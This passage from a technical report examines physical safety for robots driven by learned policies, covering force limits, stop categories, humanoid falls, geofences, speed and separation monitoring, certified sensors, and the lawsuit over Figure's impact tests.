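Designers can also build a robot that is physically unable to exceed the limit. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 recognises such machines as Class I robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (2025), by Ferraro, Freda and Pera of the Italian workplace insurer Inail, lists the conditions: moving parts of no more than 10 kg, a maximum speed of 250 millimetres per second, and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The robot has to meet them through its hardware alone, without software or safety functions. That suits a learned policy because there is no setting to change and no monitoring program to fail. But 50 newtons is only about the weight of a 5 kg object. If the robot's base moves, the base's mass also counts towards the 10 kg limit, which rules out nearly every humanoid.

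Gearing shows why strength is hard to give up. A backdrivable joint is one that a person can push back by hand, and the usual way to get it is to put few gears between the motor and the joint. Gearing multiplies a motor's torque by the gear ratio, but it multiplies the inertia of the spinning rotor by the square of that ratio. Take a motor with one newton-metre of torque and a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kilogram square metres, driving an arm half a metre long:

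| | Gear ratio 100 to 1 | Gear ratio 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | 100 newton-metres | 10 newton-metres |
| Maximum push at the hand | 200 newtons | 20 newtons |
| Mass that the rotor adds at the hand | 4 kg | 0.04 kg |

With the lower gear ratio, the rotor's inertia adds almost nothing to the impact. But the arm can lift only about 2 kg instead of 20, ignoring the arm's own weight. A larger motor would restore some of the strength but make the arm heavier.

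Padding reduces collision forces with less loss of strength than torque caps. It acts as a second spring in series with the tissue. Padding as stiff as the chest halves the combined stiffness and raises the speed limit in the chest example from 0.63 to 0.89 metres per second. It must compress by 11 mm to do this, and it stops helping once it is fully compressed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared calculations of this kind with measured collisions on two arms, a UR10e and a KUKA iiwa. At one place on the UR10e, the standard's formula gave a speed limit of 0.26 metres per second, and a version that included the skin's softness gave 0.35. The modified formula was more accurate overall when the arms were covered with a skin. However, padding doesn't reduce the force of a steady squeeze, so a padded robot still needs its torque caps.

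### How the limits are tested

Testers can check the calculated limits by letting the robot hit or squeeze an instrument that takes the place of the body part. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) specifies these instruments and how to use them, with separate methods for crushing and impact. In an impact test, the measuring unit can move, as a free arm would, or stay fixed while the tester converts the reading. The document covers robots for professional use, though people can apply its methods to consumer robots. It does not cover friction or shearing, such as a blade sliding across a palm.

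It also doesn't specify how to find the contacts that need testing. With a fixed program, an engineer can follow the arm's path and look for places where it could trap a hand, but a VLA has no fixed path. Twenty points on a robot, twelve body regions and both types of contact make 480 combinations for a single payload and pose.

Testing the limits makes more sense than testing the policy. The tester runs the arm at the highest speed and force that the safety controller permits, with the heaviest payload and in the worst poses. If the readings are acceptable, nothing the policy outputs can produce a worse result under those conditions. Robotiq tested its Hand-E gripper this way, using springs and damping material to imitate fingers, hands and lower arms. The company closed the gripper at maximum speed and force, with no safety functions switched on, and measured less than 140 newtons. This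 is a manufacturer's test of its own product. As Robotiq points out, it applies only to the standard fingers, so a sharper fingertip would need a new test.

For Class I robots, ISO 10218-1 has a separate test that measures the maximum clamping force downwards and sideways. Ferraro and colleagues, who worked from the final drafts, criticise the wording because the drafts do not clearly define "clamping force" and give the minimum contact area as 0.5 square centimetres in one place and 1 in another. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre on the smaller area and 50 on the larger. Both pressures are below the pain thresholds from Mainz, so the ambiguity matters more for comparing test results than for protecting people from pain.

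The other concern, which matters more in practice, is that the safety functions of a Class I robot need to reach only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can achieve. The robot's protective stop depends on these functions, although the 50-newton limit does not. If the arm is holding a soldering iron, the stop may matter more than the force limit, and the company that installs the robot may have to add a more reliable stop.

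### The lawsuit over Figure's impact tests

A lawsuit against the humanoid maker Figure centres on measurements of impact force. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks (1)* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). He alleges that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns as it moved towards selling robots for homes.

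Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) summarizes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that the Figure 02 robot hit with more than twenty times the force at which people feel pain in impact tests, more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missing an employee. It alleges that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

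The summary doesn't identify the body region used for the factor of twenty. For the chest, that factor would mean a force of more than 2,800 newtons measured against the clamped limit, or more than 5,600 against the transient limit. Force is proportional to speed in the formula, so a robot that exceeds its limit twentyfold would have to move at a twentieth of the tested speed to meet the limit, unless the company also made it lighter or softer.

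Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, according to the complaint as summarised in DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The company, also according to the complaint, attributed the dismissal at the time to a change in business direction. A Figure spokesperson has since said that he was dismissed for poor performance and that the company will "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial.

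## Stop conditions

Figure allegedly dropped the certification of its emergency stop, one of three stopping functions listed in ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025). An emergency stop starts when a person presses a button because something is going wrong. A protective stop starts automatically, for example when somebody walks through a light curtain or the arm exceeds its speed limit. According to the OPC Foundation, the 2011 edition already required at least one protective stop function for connecting external safety devices. A normal stop ends work when nothing is wrong, such as at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 edition also calls for a safety function for normal stops, so that the robot doesn't, for instance, drop its load.

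These names describe why a robot stops. How it stops is a separate choice among three stop categories defined in the electrical standard IEC 60204-1. The first two columns of the table follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*.

| Category | What happens to the power | Typical arm bolted to the floor | Humanoid on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls, unless its pose is stable without power |
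| 1 | On while the robot brakes, then off | Motors slow the arm, then brakes hold it | Must reach a stable pose before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on | Motors hold the arm still | Keeps balancing |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. An arm moving around someone's head could therefore hit it. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path. Universal Robots still uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault, because the software that would keep the arm on its path may have failed.

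The same trigger can lead to different kinds of stop. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* says installers can set the emergency and protective stop inputs to either category 0 or category 1. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function* says to base the choice on an assessment of the machine's risks, and gives category 0 priority. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for emergency shutdowns because the drives keep their power. A robot that stays powered while standing still near people also needs monitored standstill, a safety function that detects any movement and triggers a stop.

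### Why a stop cannot wait for the policy

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a robot moves at 0.5 metres per second and executes action chunks that last one second. If a person steps in front of it just as a chunk begins, and the robot finishes the chunk before responding, it travels 50 cm before it starts to brake. With a drive-level stop that reacts in 10 milliseconds, it travels only 5 mm before braking. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes about another 6 cm in either case, so the totals are about 56 cm and 7 cm.

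Shorter chunks narrow the gap, but the policy may also fail to output a stop because it does not recognise the person or because the server running it has crashed. The signal for a protective stop should therefore go from the sensor through the safety controller to the drives, without passing through the policy.

The policy's earlier outputs can still affect the robot when it restarts. Part of an old action chunk may remain in memory, based on images from before the person arrived. If the policy kept sending joint targets during the stop, those targets may also be far from the arm's actual position, and a controller that computes torque from the difference will jerk the arm toward them when power returns. The software should discard the old chunk and set the targets to the arm's actual position. ISO 10218-1 includes an interlock against unintended restarts, and Kollmorgen warns that resetting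 a stop must not create a hazard.

### What a category 1 stop guarantees

A category 1 stop often does not guarantee controlled braking. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* states that, for the drives it covers, the controlled stop is not safety-relevant, and wenglor describes the category as a time-delayed disconnection. In such designs, the safety-rated part is the timer that eventually cuts the power.

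Cutting power after a fixed time, whether or not the robot has stopped, is acceptable for most arms. If the timer is set to half a second and the controlled braking fails, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 25 cm before the power goes off and the mechanical brakes stop it. On a humanoid, the same timer may cut the power while the robot is still standing. If the robot needs two seconds to kneel and the timer allows one, it will fall even if the timer works correctly.

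### Falling as a hazard of stopping

In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that cutting a humanoid's power can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, and the physics supports him. Bivans advises ISO's robotics committee through the American expert group, but he is also chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems for robots.

A humanoid with a mass of 129 kg and a height of 1.8 m, roughly the size of Agility Robotics' newest robot, would release up to about 1,100 joules in a fall if its centre of mass were 0.9 m above the floor. Only part of that energy would go into a person, but even one per cent would be seven times the 1.57 joules that the chest absorbed at the permitted speed in the collision example for force limits. If the robot fell rigidly, it could also hit someone 1.8 m away, who might be well outside the reach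 of its arms.

Keeping the power on doesn't let a humanoid stop immediately either. A simple model of walking treats the robot as a single mass at height h, supported by a leg with no mass. To come to rest while moving at speed v, the robot must place its support ahead of its centre of mass by

distance = v × √(h / g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass at 0.9 m and a speed of 0.5 metres per second, this gives 15 cm. If the toes reach only 10 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the robot has to take another step before it can stand still. At 1.5 metres per second the distance is 45 cm, which means a long step or several short ones. So if a person is standing where the robot needs to put its foot, the robot can't simply freeze.

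Stopping a humanoid safely is even harder after a fault. An industrial arm can respond to almost any fault, including one in its safety controller, by cutting power. A humanoid has to keep balancing after the first fault for long enough to get down safely, so it needs some redundancy in its sensors, computers and power supply. The power supply is included because a dead battery causes a category 0 stop, whichever category the designer chose.

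### How Agility changed Digit's stop

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of its Digit robot at first had only a remote emergency stop for functional safety. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit fell over if communication with it failed.

The standard practice is to stop a robot when the connection to its emergency stop is lost, because otherwise a broken cable could disable the emergency stop without anybody noticing. With an arm, a false alarm of this kind interrupts production for a few minutes, but with Digit, a radio problem could make a heavy machine fall when there was no danger.

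Agility next put the PL d safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop, so a lost connection now triggers a controlled stop instead of a fall. Agility also gave customers' staff a control pendant. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) also lists a safety-rated protocol for messages between devices.

Agility didn't consider this enough to let people work beside the robot. It kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers, in what it calls a workcell, because of the risks from the robot's motion and stability. The barriers protect people even if the category 1 stop fails, as long as they leave enough room for the robot to fall inside them. They also take up a lot of space, and Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained of having to surround each robot with a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", in Claims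 Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and designed it to work near people without barriers. The robot detects people with AI and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner. It weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and has an independent safety controller, according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). Early access begins in mid-2027, with wider availability late that year. In October, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that FORT is supplying a pendant that lets a person stop the robot.

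Kneeling is a sensible way to stop because it lowers the centre of mass, so the robot has less energy to release in a fall, and a well-designed kneeling pose can remain stable when the power goes off. Agility also describes a partial stop in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, saying that a robot approaching a person should recognise them and power off parts of itself. Cutting power to the arms while the legs keep balancing would remove one hazard without causing a fall, provided the arms aren't carrying anything that could drop.

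None of this yet shows how often the stop works. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 operating hours for Agility's robots. Even if those hours included no dangerous failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 46 per million hours, and PL d allows at most one. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, and *Built for the Real World* gives no count of stops or falls. Agility's chairman, Shelton (2026), told a US Senate subcommittee in March that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". For Digit 5, that data would have to include how often the robot falls while stopping.

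### When balance becomes part of the safety function

When a humanoid stops next to someone, keeping its balance counts as a safety function. If the safety controller correctly triggers a stop but the robot falls onto the person, the safety function has failed, regardless of the controller's rating.

This is a problem because balance controllers are increasingly learned. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned controller that Agility developed with NVIDIA's simulation software. *Built for the Real World* doesn't specify which controller balances Digit during a category 1 stop. If it is the learned one, the argument for keeping hard limits outside the policy is weaker, because carrying out the stop still depends on a learned component.

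Suppose a humanoid works 20 hours a day, makes ten protective stops a day, and falls in one of every 1,000 stops. It would fall once every 2,000 hours, or 500 times per million hours. To get down to one fall per million hours, the upper end of the PL d range, it could fall only once in 500,000 stops. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million stops without a fall.

The comparison slightly overstates the robot's danger, because a fall injures someone only if they are within reach. But protective stops near people happen because someone is close.

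Bivans wants robots to slow down, reroute or pause before they resort to an emergency stop. Fewer emergency stops would mean fewer falls. If this approach prevented nine out of ten, the robot in the example would fall 50 times per million hours. But the system would have to judge how serious each situation is, and if it misjudged, the robot could slow down when it should have stopped.

Designers can also reduce their dependence on learned balance by using a separate, simpler controller just for lowering the robot to the ground, and testing it much more thoroughly than the one that walks. They can limit walking speed so that one short step is always enough. A wheeled base wide enough to stand without power avoids the problem almost entirely, though it can't climb stairs. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain a bigger safety risk near people than similar machines on wheels.

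### A hot pan and a person's weight

A safe state is one the robot can reach and stay in without endangering anyone. Whether stopping puts the robot in a safe state depends on what it is holding.

Consider an arm carrying a 24 cm pan of hot oil at 0.5 metres per second. While the arm brakes, the surface of the oil tilts with a slope roughly equal to the deceleration divided by g. Braking at 5 metres per second squared stops the pan in 2.5 cm but raises the oil by about 6 cm at the front edge. Braking at 1 metre per second squared raises it by 1.2 cm, ignoring sloshing, but the pan travels 12.5 cm. The faster stop is better if someone is about to walk into the arm, but it could spill oil on someone already standing in front of the pan.

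A robot holding a pan of hot oil is still a hazard after it stops. An arm on a fixed base can hold the pan until somebody takes it, as long as the gripper stays closed without power. A humanoid that kneels lowers the pan by perhaps half a metre, possibly to the height of a child's face. It might be better to put the pan on a counter first, but then the robot is continuing part of its task under another controller rather than simply stopping.

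Stopping safely is harder when the robot is holding a person. Suppose a care robot is helping an adult out of bed and supporting 40 kg, half the person's weight. If its arms lose power when the person is half a metre above the floor, the person could land at about 3 metres per second. If the arms lock instead, the person may be left hanging with their ribs pressed against a metal forearm, unable to get free. Neither outcome is safe, so the robot needs to lower the person gently, which takes five seconds at 0.1 metres per second.

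The robot also has to stay upright during those five seconds. If the 40 kg load is 0.4 m in front of a 130 kg robot, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 9 cm, nearly as far as the toes reach in the walking example. If the person then slips out of the robot's grip, the centre of mass suddenly moves back.

In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) writes that stopping a physical action midway can create its own risks, and recommends that engineers approve an exit for each situation in advance. In a conventional program, they can attach one to each step, such as "hold still" while the gripper is empty and "lower slowly" while it is carrying someone. A VLA outputs a stream of action chunks without labelled steps, so engineers have nothing to attach the exits to.

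The safety controller could choose how to stop the robot based on quantities it can measure, such as whether the gripper is closed and how much weight the arms are bearing. But these measurements don't distinguish hot oil from cold water, so if a robot may carry either, the stop has to be safe for hot oil. For some loads, no single stop is safe in every situation, so the owner has to exclude the task or keep other people away while the robot does it.

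### The draft standard for robots that balance

Standards written for arms bolted to the floor are a poor fit for robots like Digit. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers bipeds, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, with any number of arms. It deals with the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover integrating the robot into a workplace.

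The draft largely excludes both difficult cases. It applies only where the public has no access or restricted access, so it doesn't cover homes. It also excludes hazards from handling dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, and a pan of boiling oil could reasonably count as one. For fixed robots, ISO 10218-2 has a similar exclusion for dangerous loads and also excludes lifting or transporting people (ISO, 2025).

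In mid-2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee members were reviewing it. Wider comment, voting and final approval come later. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put completion in July 2028. Automation World allowed up to four years. Digit 5 should therefore reach its first customers at least a year before the standard that best fits it. Agility is helping to write that standard, so it probably has a good idea of the requirements, but nobody can certify a robot to the standard until it is finished.

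China is also considering mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, reported for the news agency Xinhua that the industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on whether to start these projects. The standards are therefore still some way off.

### Measuring stopping time and distance

Measuring stopping time and distance is well established for industrial arms, and ISO 10218-1 has a mandatory annex on it. In a typical test, the engineer drives a joint at a known speed with a known load, triggers a stop, and records the joint's position until it comes to rest. The time runs from the stop signal to standstill, and the distance includes any movement before the brakes engage. Manufacturers commonly test at one third, two thirds and all of the maximum speed, load and reach, which makes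 27 combinations for each joint and stop category.

The standard also includes safety functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance while the robot works. They suit a learned policy because the safety controller can hold the arm to speeds from which it can stop within the limit, regardless of the policy's commands. With the earlier example's 10-millisecond reaction time and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a stopping distance limit of 10 cm allows speeds up to about 0.61 metres per second.

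A humanoid needs a much larger test because its stopping distance depends on which foot is on the ground, how slippery the floor is and what it is carrying. Three speeds, three loads, three floor surfaces, four directions and ten points in the walking cycle make 1,080 combinations, and a learned balance controller may still fail in untested conditions between two of them. The tester also has to record whether the robot ended up in a stable pose, because a robot that has fallen and stopped moving also counts as being at standstill.

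Gill-Lakhowal suggests randomly choosing moments to withdraw a robot's permission to act, then comparing what it does with the approved exit. Random timing is useful for a humanoid because the stop can come mid-step or while the robot is lifting a box onto a shelf. If the robot makes 300 such stops without falling, its true fall rate could still be as high as 1%, and that figure applies only to the floors, loads and speeds tested.

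## Geofences and safe distances

A geofence is a boundary that a robot, or part of it, may not cross or may cross only at reduced speed. The robot's stopping distance also determines how far this boundary must be from whatever it protects. A geofence can be a fixed limit on an arm's movement, a line on a map, or a zone that moves with a person. Each type requires a different measurement, and a VLA does not output any of these measurements.

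| Fence | Example | What the system must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on joints or workspace | The hand stays below shoulder height | Joint angles |
| Boundary on a map | The robot stays out of the kitchen | The robot's position in the building |
| Moving zone around people | The robot stops within 1.09 m of anyone | Where people are |

### Fixed limits

Encoders measure the angle of each joint. The safety controller calculates the hand's position from these angles and the arm's dimensions, without a camera or map, and stops the arm before the hand crosses the limit. An error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder shifts the calculated position of a hand one metre away by less than 2 mm.

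*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers software limits in more depth than the previous edition. The 2025 edition also requires checksums that show whether anyone has changed the safety settings.

A fixed limit moves with the robot's base, so it can end up in the wrong place. If an engineer sets a plane at the edge of a workbench and the robot rolls forward half a metre, the plane will be half a metre past the edge.

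### Boundaries on a map

A VLA may recognise a kitchen in its camera images, but it doesn't output the robot's coordinates. A geofence around the kitchen therefore needs a separate way to locate the robot. If a robot estimates its position from the turning of its wheels, and the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, it will be off by half a metre after 50 m. The robot could then be in the kitchen while the software places it in the hall. Fixed references, such as the ultrasonic beacons in the Fraunhofer laboratory, keep the error from growing.

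A sensor at the boundary makes localisation unnecessary. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres for a small humanoid, the Unitree G1. A conveyor encloses most of the cell, and a light curtain covers the open side. The curtain triggers a stop if a person or the robot breaks it.

Certified components carry the signal until it leaves the safety controller by radio. An ordinary computer on the robot then receives it and sends the walking controller a halt command, and Ding and colleagues claim no performance level for that part. The robot also has a lidar (a laser distance sensor) that stops it near obstacles, but they left this out of the safety argument because nobody has established its reliability or independence. The curtain is also limited because the robot may be standing right behind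 it when somebody reaches through.

A hard geofence can be made advisory, as the drone maker DJI did in the US. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not enter restricted airspace. On 13 January 2025, DJI turned the restricted zones in its US flight apps into "enhanced warning zones". Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported that pilots now get an alert, but the app no longer stops them.

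DJI (2025) argued that regulators now publish their own zones, that Remote ID helps authorities identify drones in the air, and that the operator bears final responsibility. This makes some sense when a pilot is there to read the warning, but a robot running on a VLA may have nobody watching when it reaches the boundary. DJI's drones still have GPS and its apps still have a map, but DJI controlled how the drones responded to a boundary and changed that response with an update. Anyone who relies on a supplier's geofence as a hard constraint needs to know who can change how their robot responds to it.

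### The safe distance from a person

Engineers call the moving zone speed and separation monitoring. The system measures the distance to the nearest person and stops the robot while there is still enough room. The required distance is

S = v<sub>h</sub>(T<sub>r</sub> + T<sub>s</sub>) + v<sub>r</sub>T<sub>r</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + margins

where v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed towards the robot, v<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed towards the person, T<sub>r</sub> the time the system takes to react, T<sub>s</sub> the time the robot takes to brake, and S<sub>s</sub> the distance it covers while braking. ISO/TS 15066 introduced the formula for robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that it is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is binding, unlike the annex with the force limits.

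For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then brakes in 0.3 seconds, the person walks 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. Adding 0.2 m for margins gives a safe distance of 1.09 m.

The margins cover how far a person can reach into the zone before the sensor responds, plus errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's position error as typically 0.1 mm, so nearly all of the margin covers the person's reach and the error in their measured position.

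Each extra tenth of a second of detection time adds 26 cm to the zone because both the person and the robot keep moving. The table changes one factor at a time and assumes the same braking force throughout, except for the humanoid.

| Case | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Example above | 1.09 m |
| Robot slowed to 0.25 metres per second | 0.51 m |
| Detection takes 0.5 seconds | 2.13 m |
| A cloud model takes 5 seconds to respond | 13.83 m |
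| A humanoid needs 1 second and 0.5 m to stop | 2.56 m |

The humanoid's safe distance assumes that it stays upright. If it stops correctly and then falls, only the 0.2 m of margins may separate it from the person, and a robot 1.8 m tall could still hit them. Allowing for the fall as well would raise the safe distance to about 4.4 m.

The walking speed is also an assumption. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because of the size of the working space. The paper gives reaction and stopping times that add up to 0.23 seconds, so somebody who walked in at 1.6 metres per second would get 18 cm closer than the calculation allows. In a home, a child might run at 3 metres per second, which would add 56 cm to the 1.09 m.

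Robots usually slow down before they stop. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a larger warning field around it. As a person approaches, the robot's speed falls linearly from full at the outer edge of the warning field to zero at the protective field. If the protective field ends at 1.09 m and the warning field at 2.09 m, the robot moves at half speed when a person is at 1.59 m. As long as the protective field is large enough for the robot to stop from full speed before a person reaches it, only the final stop has to be safety-rated, and ordinary software can do the slowing.

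This arrangement works with any policy, but the robot stops more than a metre away, so it can't hand somebody a cup. For a handover, the robot has to slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable, and the force limits apply inside the zone instead of the stop.

### Certified sensors

The usual sensor for this job is a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane and triggers a stop when something enters a set area. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Knut Sandven, chief executive of the sensor company Sonair, points out that such a scanner covers only a slice at about leg height and can miss a person leaning in or a shelf overhead. He adds that engineers compensate with large margins and low speeds. Sonair sells a competing product, but Sandven is right about the geometry, because when someone bends towards the robot,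 their head may be half a metre ahead of their legs.

Sonair's ADAR One uses ultrasound to detect people and objects at all heights. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) rates it PL d, with 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours. PL d allows up to one such failure per million hours for the whole safety function. A robot that depends on four of these sensors reaches 0.6 before counting the safety controller and the drives. The certificate therefore requires a calculation for the complete chain.

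The standard for such sensors describes detection in optical terms, with test pieces of a given diameter. Whether an ultrasonic sensor detects an object depends on how well the object reflects sound, so Sonair had to define equivalent acoustic tests. It claims to have the first ultrasonic sensor to meet these standards. Other companies have certified 3D systems that use different sensing methods. *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (Vision Systems Design, 2026) describes a system that measures the travel time of light.

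DGUV states that engineers should assume the same walking speed, 1.6 metres per second, for three-dimensional zones. But nobody can reach over or under a well-shaped 3D zone.

Sonair's certificate covers detecting "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size, but not telling them apart. A robot that picks up boxes has to approach objects while keeping away from people, so it uses learned detection to tell them apart.

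### Learned detection of people

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks and a depth camera to detect people near a KUKA arm and, in some versions, their individual body parts. When someone came too close, the arm slowed to a speed allowed by the contact limits for that part of the body. This cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology.

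Bricher and Müller measured the reaction time by having the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera and timing how long the arm took to slow down. The worst delays came when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. They ran this test for 300 seconds with each network. The longest delay in 300 seconds is a useful estimate, but safety standards require the worst case, and delays may be longer when the processor is busy. They describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system.

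Companies are now trying to certify this kind of detection. Agility Robotics uses NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer in Digit 5 to detect people from the robot itself. IGX Thor combines a processor for large neural networks with a Functional Safety Island, a separate section of the chip with its own power, clock and connections. NVIDIA rates the island as capable of SIL 3, a safety grade roughly equivalent to performance level e (PL e). The island is part of Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's package of safety hardware and software. Controls, Drives & Automation reported that TÜV Rheinland was inspecting IGX Thor and the Halos operating system for certification readiness, and that the software was in early access.

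The safety island's rating covers faults in that part of the chip, not how often a neural network on the main processor fails to detect a person crouching behind a pallet.

### NVIDIA's cameras in the building

Walls, loads and other vehicles can block a robot's own sensors. NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In design therefore uses cameras mounted around the building. NVIDIA describes four steps:

1. A neural network finds people and vehicles in the camera images, tracks them from one camera to the next, and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area or a forklift crossing a line.
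2. An input monitor checks whether the network's output is still trustworthy. It looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and scenes unlike the training data, for example after the lights dim.
3. An event integrator combines reports from several cameras. It passes on only those with high confidence and discards any that arrive too late.
4. A state machine, a program with a fixed list of conditions and responses, runs on the Functional Safety Island. It can stop a robot, change its speed or switch off some of its own safety sensing.

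NVIDIA's main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift moves very slowly or stops because its sensors misidentify the walls and cargo as obstacles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show no workers in the loading area, the state machine mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. If a worker steps into the area or the input monitor raises an alert, the state machine turns the system back on. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

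NVIDIA claims that adding external cameras is faster and more reliable than using onboard sensing alone. That is plausible when the cameras can trigger additional stops. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* also describes virtual tripwires that manage mobile robots at blind corners, where the robots still have their own scanners if the cameras fail. But while a forklift's safety system is muted, a worker who walks towards it depends entirely on the cameras.

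The whole chain, from the cameras to the message that restores the forklift's sensing, then has to be as reliable as the protection it replaces. Suppose a worker enters the loading area once an hour during muting, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. The protection would fail 100 times per million hours, and PL d allows at most one failure in that time. To meet that limit, the system could miss only one entry in a million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million entries without a miss. Not every miss would hurt someone, but a hundredfold gap is large. Using several cameras narrows the gap only if they don't all miss the same people.

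A high confidence threshold is sensible for acting on "the area is empty", but for "a worker has entered" it would delay or discard the most important reports. Developers can customise this step, and for muting they should make it easy to restore the sensing and hard to switch it off. A missing message should also count as a reason to restore it. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* specifies that fused events reach the state machine through a gateway based on UDP, a network protocol that doesn't guarantee delivery. The same page makes the company that installs the system responsible for the decision logic, and therefore for much of the safety argument.

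The monitored area also has to be large enough. Suppose the forklift moves at 1.5 metres per second and needs one second and 0.75 m to stop. If the cameras take 0.5 seconds to restore the forklift's sensing, and that sensing takes another 0.1 seconds to react, the formula gives 4.41 m with the same 0.2 m of margins. The edge of the area must be at least that far from anywhere the muted forklift can be.

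### Zones stated in words

People usually describe a boundary in words rather than coordinates. For example, a nurse might tell a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn such an instruction into a short form with fields for the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and the maximum speed. A vision system finds the object and marks it on a map. A shield then simulates possible movements and replaces commands that would break the rule.

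In simulation, the robot obeyed instructions to stay out of an area, such as "avoid the swimming pool", in all 20 trials (four instructions, five trials each), compared with 25% for a version that only avoided collisions. With so few trials, the true violation rate could still be about 14%. The robot obeyed instructions to slow down near something in 93% of trials. With vaguer instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs", it never broke the rule but was sometimes too cautious, and it reached its goal only 60% of the time.

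GPT-4o filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight, which is the right response to an ambiguous rule. Current models would probably need to ask less often. The vision system is harder to trust. The simulations used perfect position estimates and noise-free sensors, but Feng and colleagues note that missed objects and position drift can put a zone in the wrong place. They also state that the shield is not formally guaranteed to keep the robot safe indefinitely. In a cluttered real office, their robot did obey an instruction not to go under a standing desk.

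### Battery terminals

Some boundaries depend on the distances to two points at once. A metal part can safely come close to either terminal of a charged battery cell, but it can short-circuit the cell if it comes close to both. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates this hazard with a robot, controlled by OpenVLA, carrying an object past terminals 50 mm apart. It counts a hazard whenever the object comes within 20 mm of both terminals at once.

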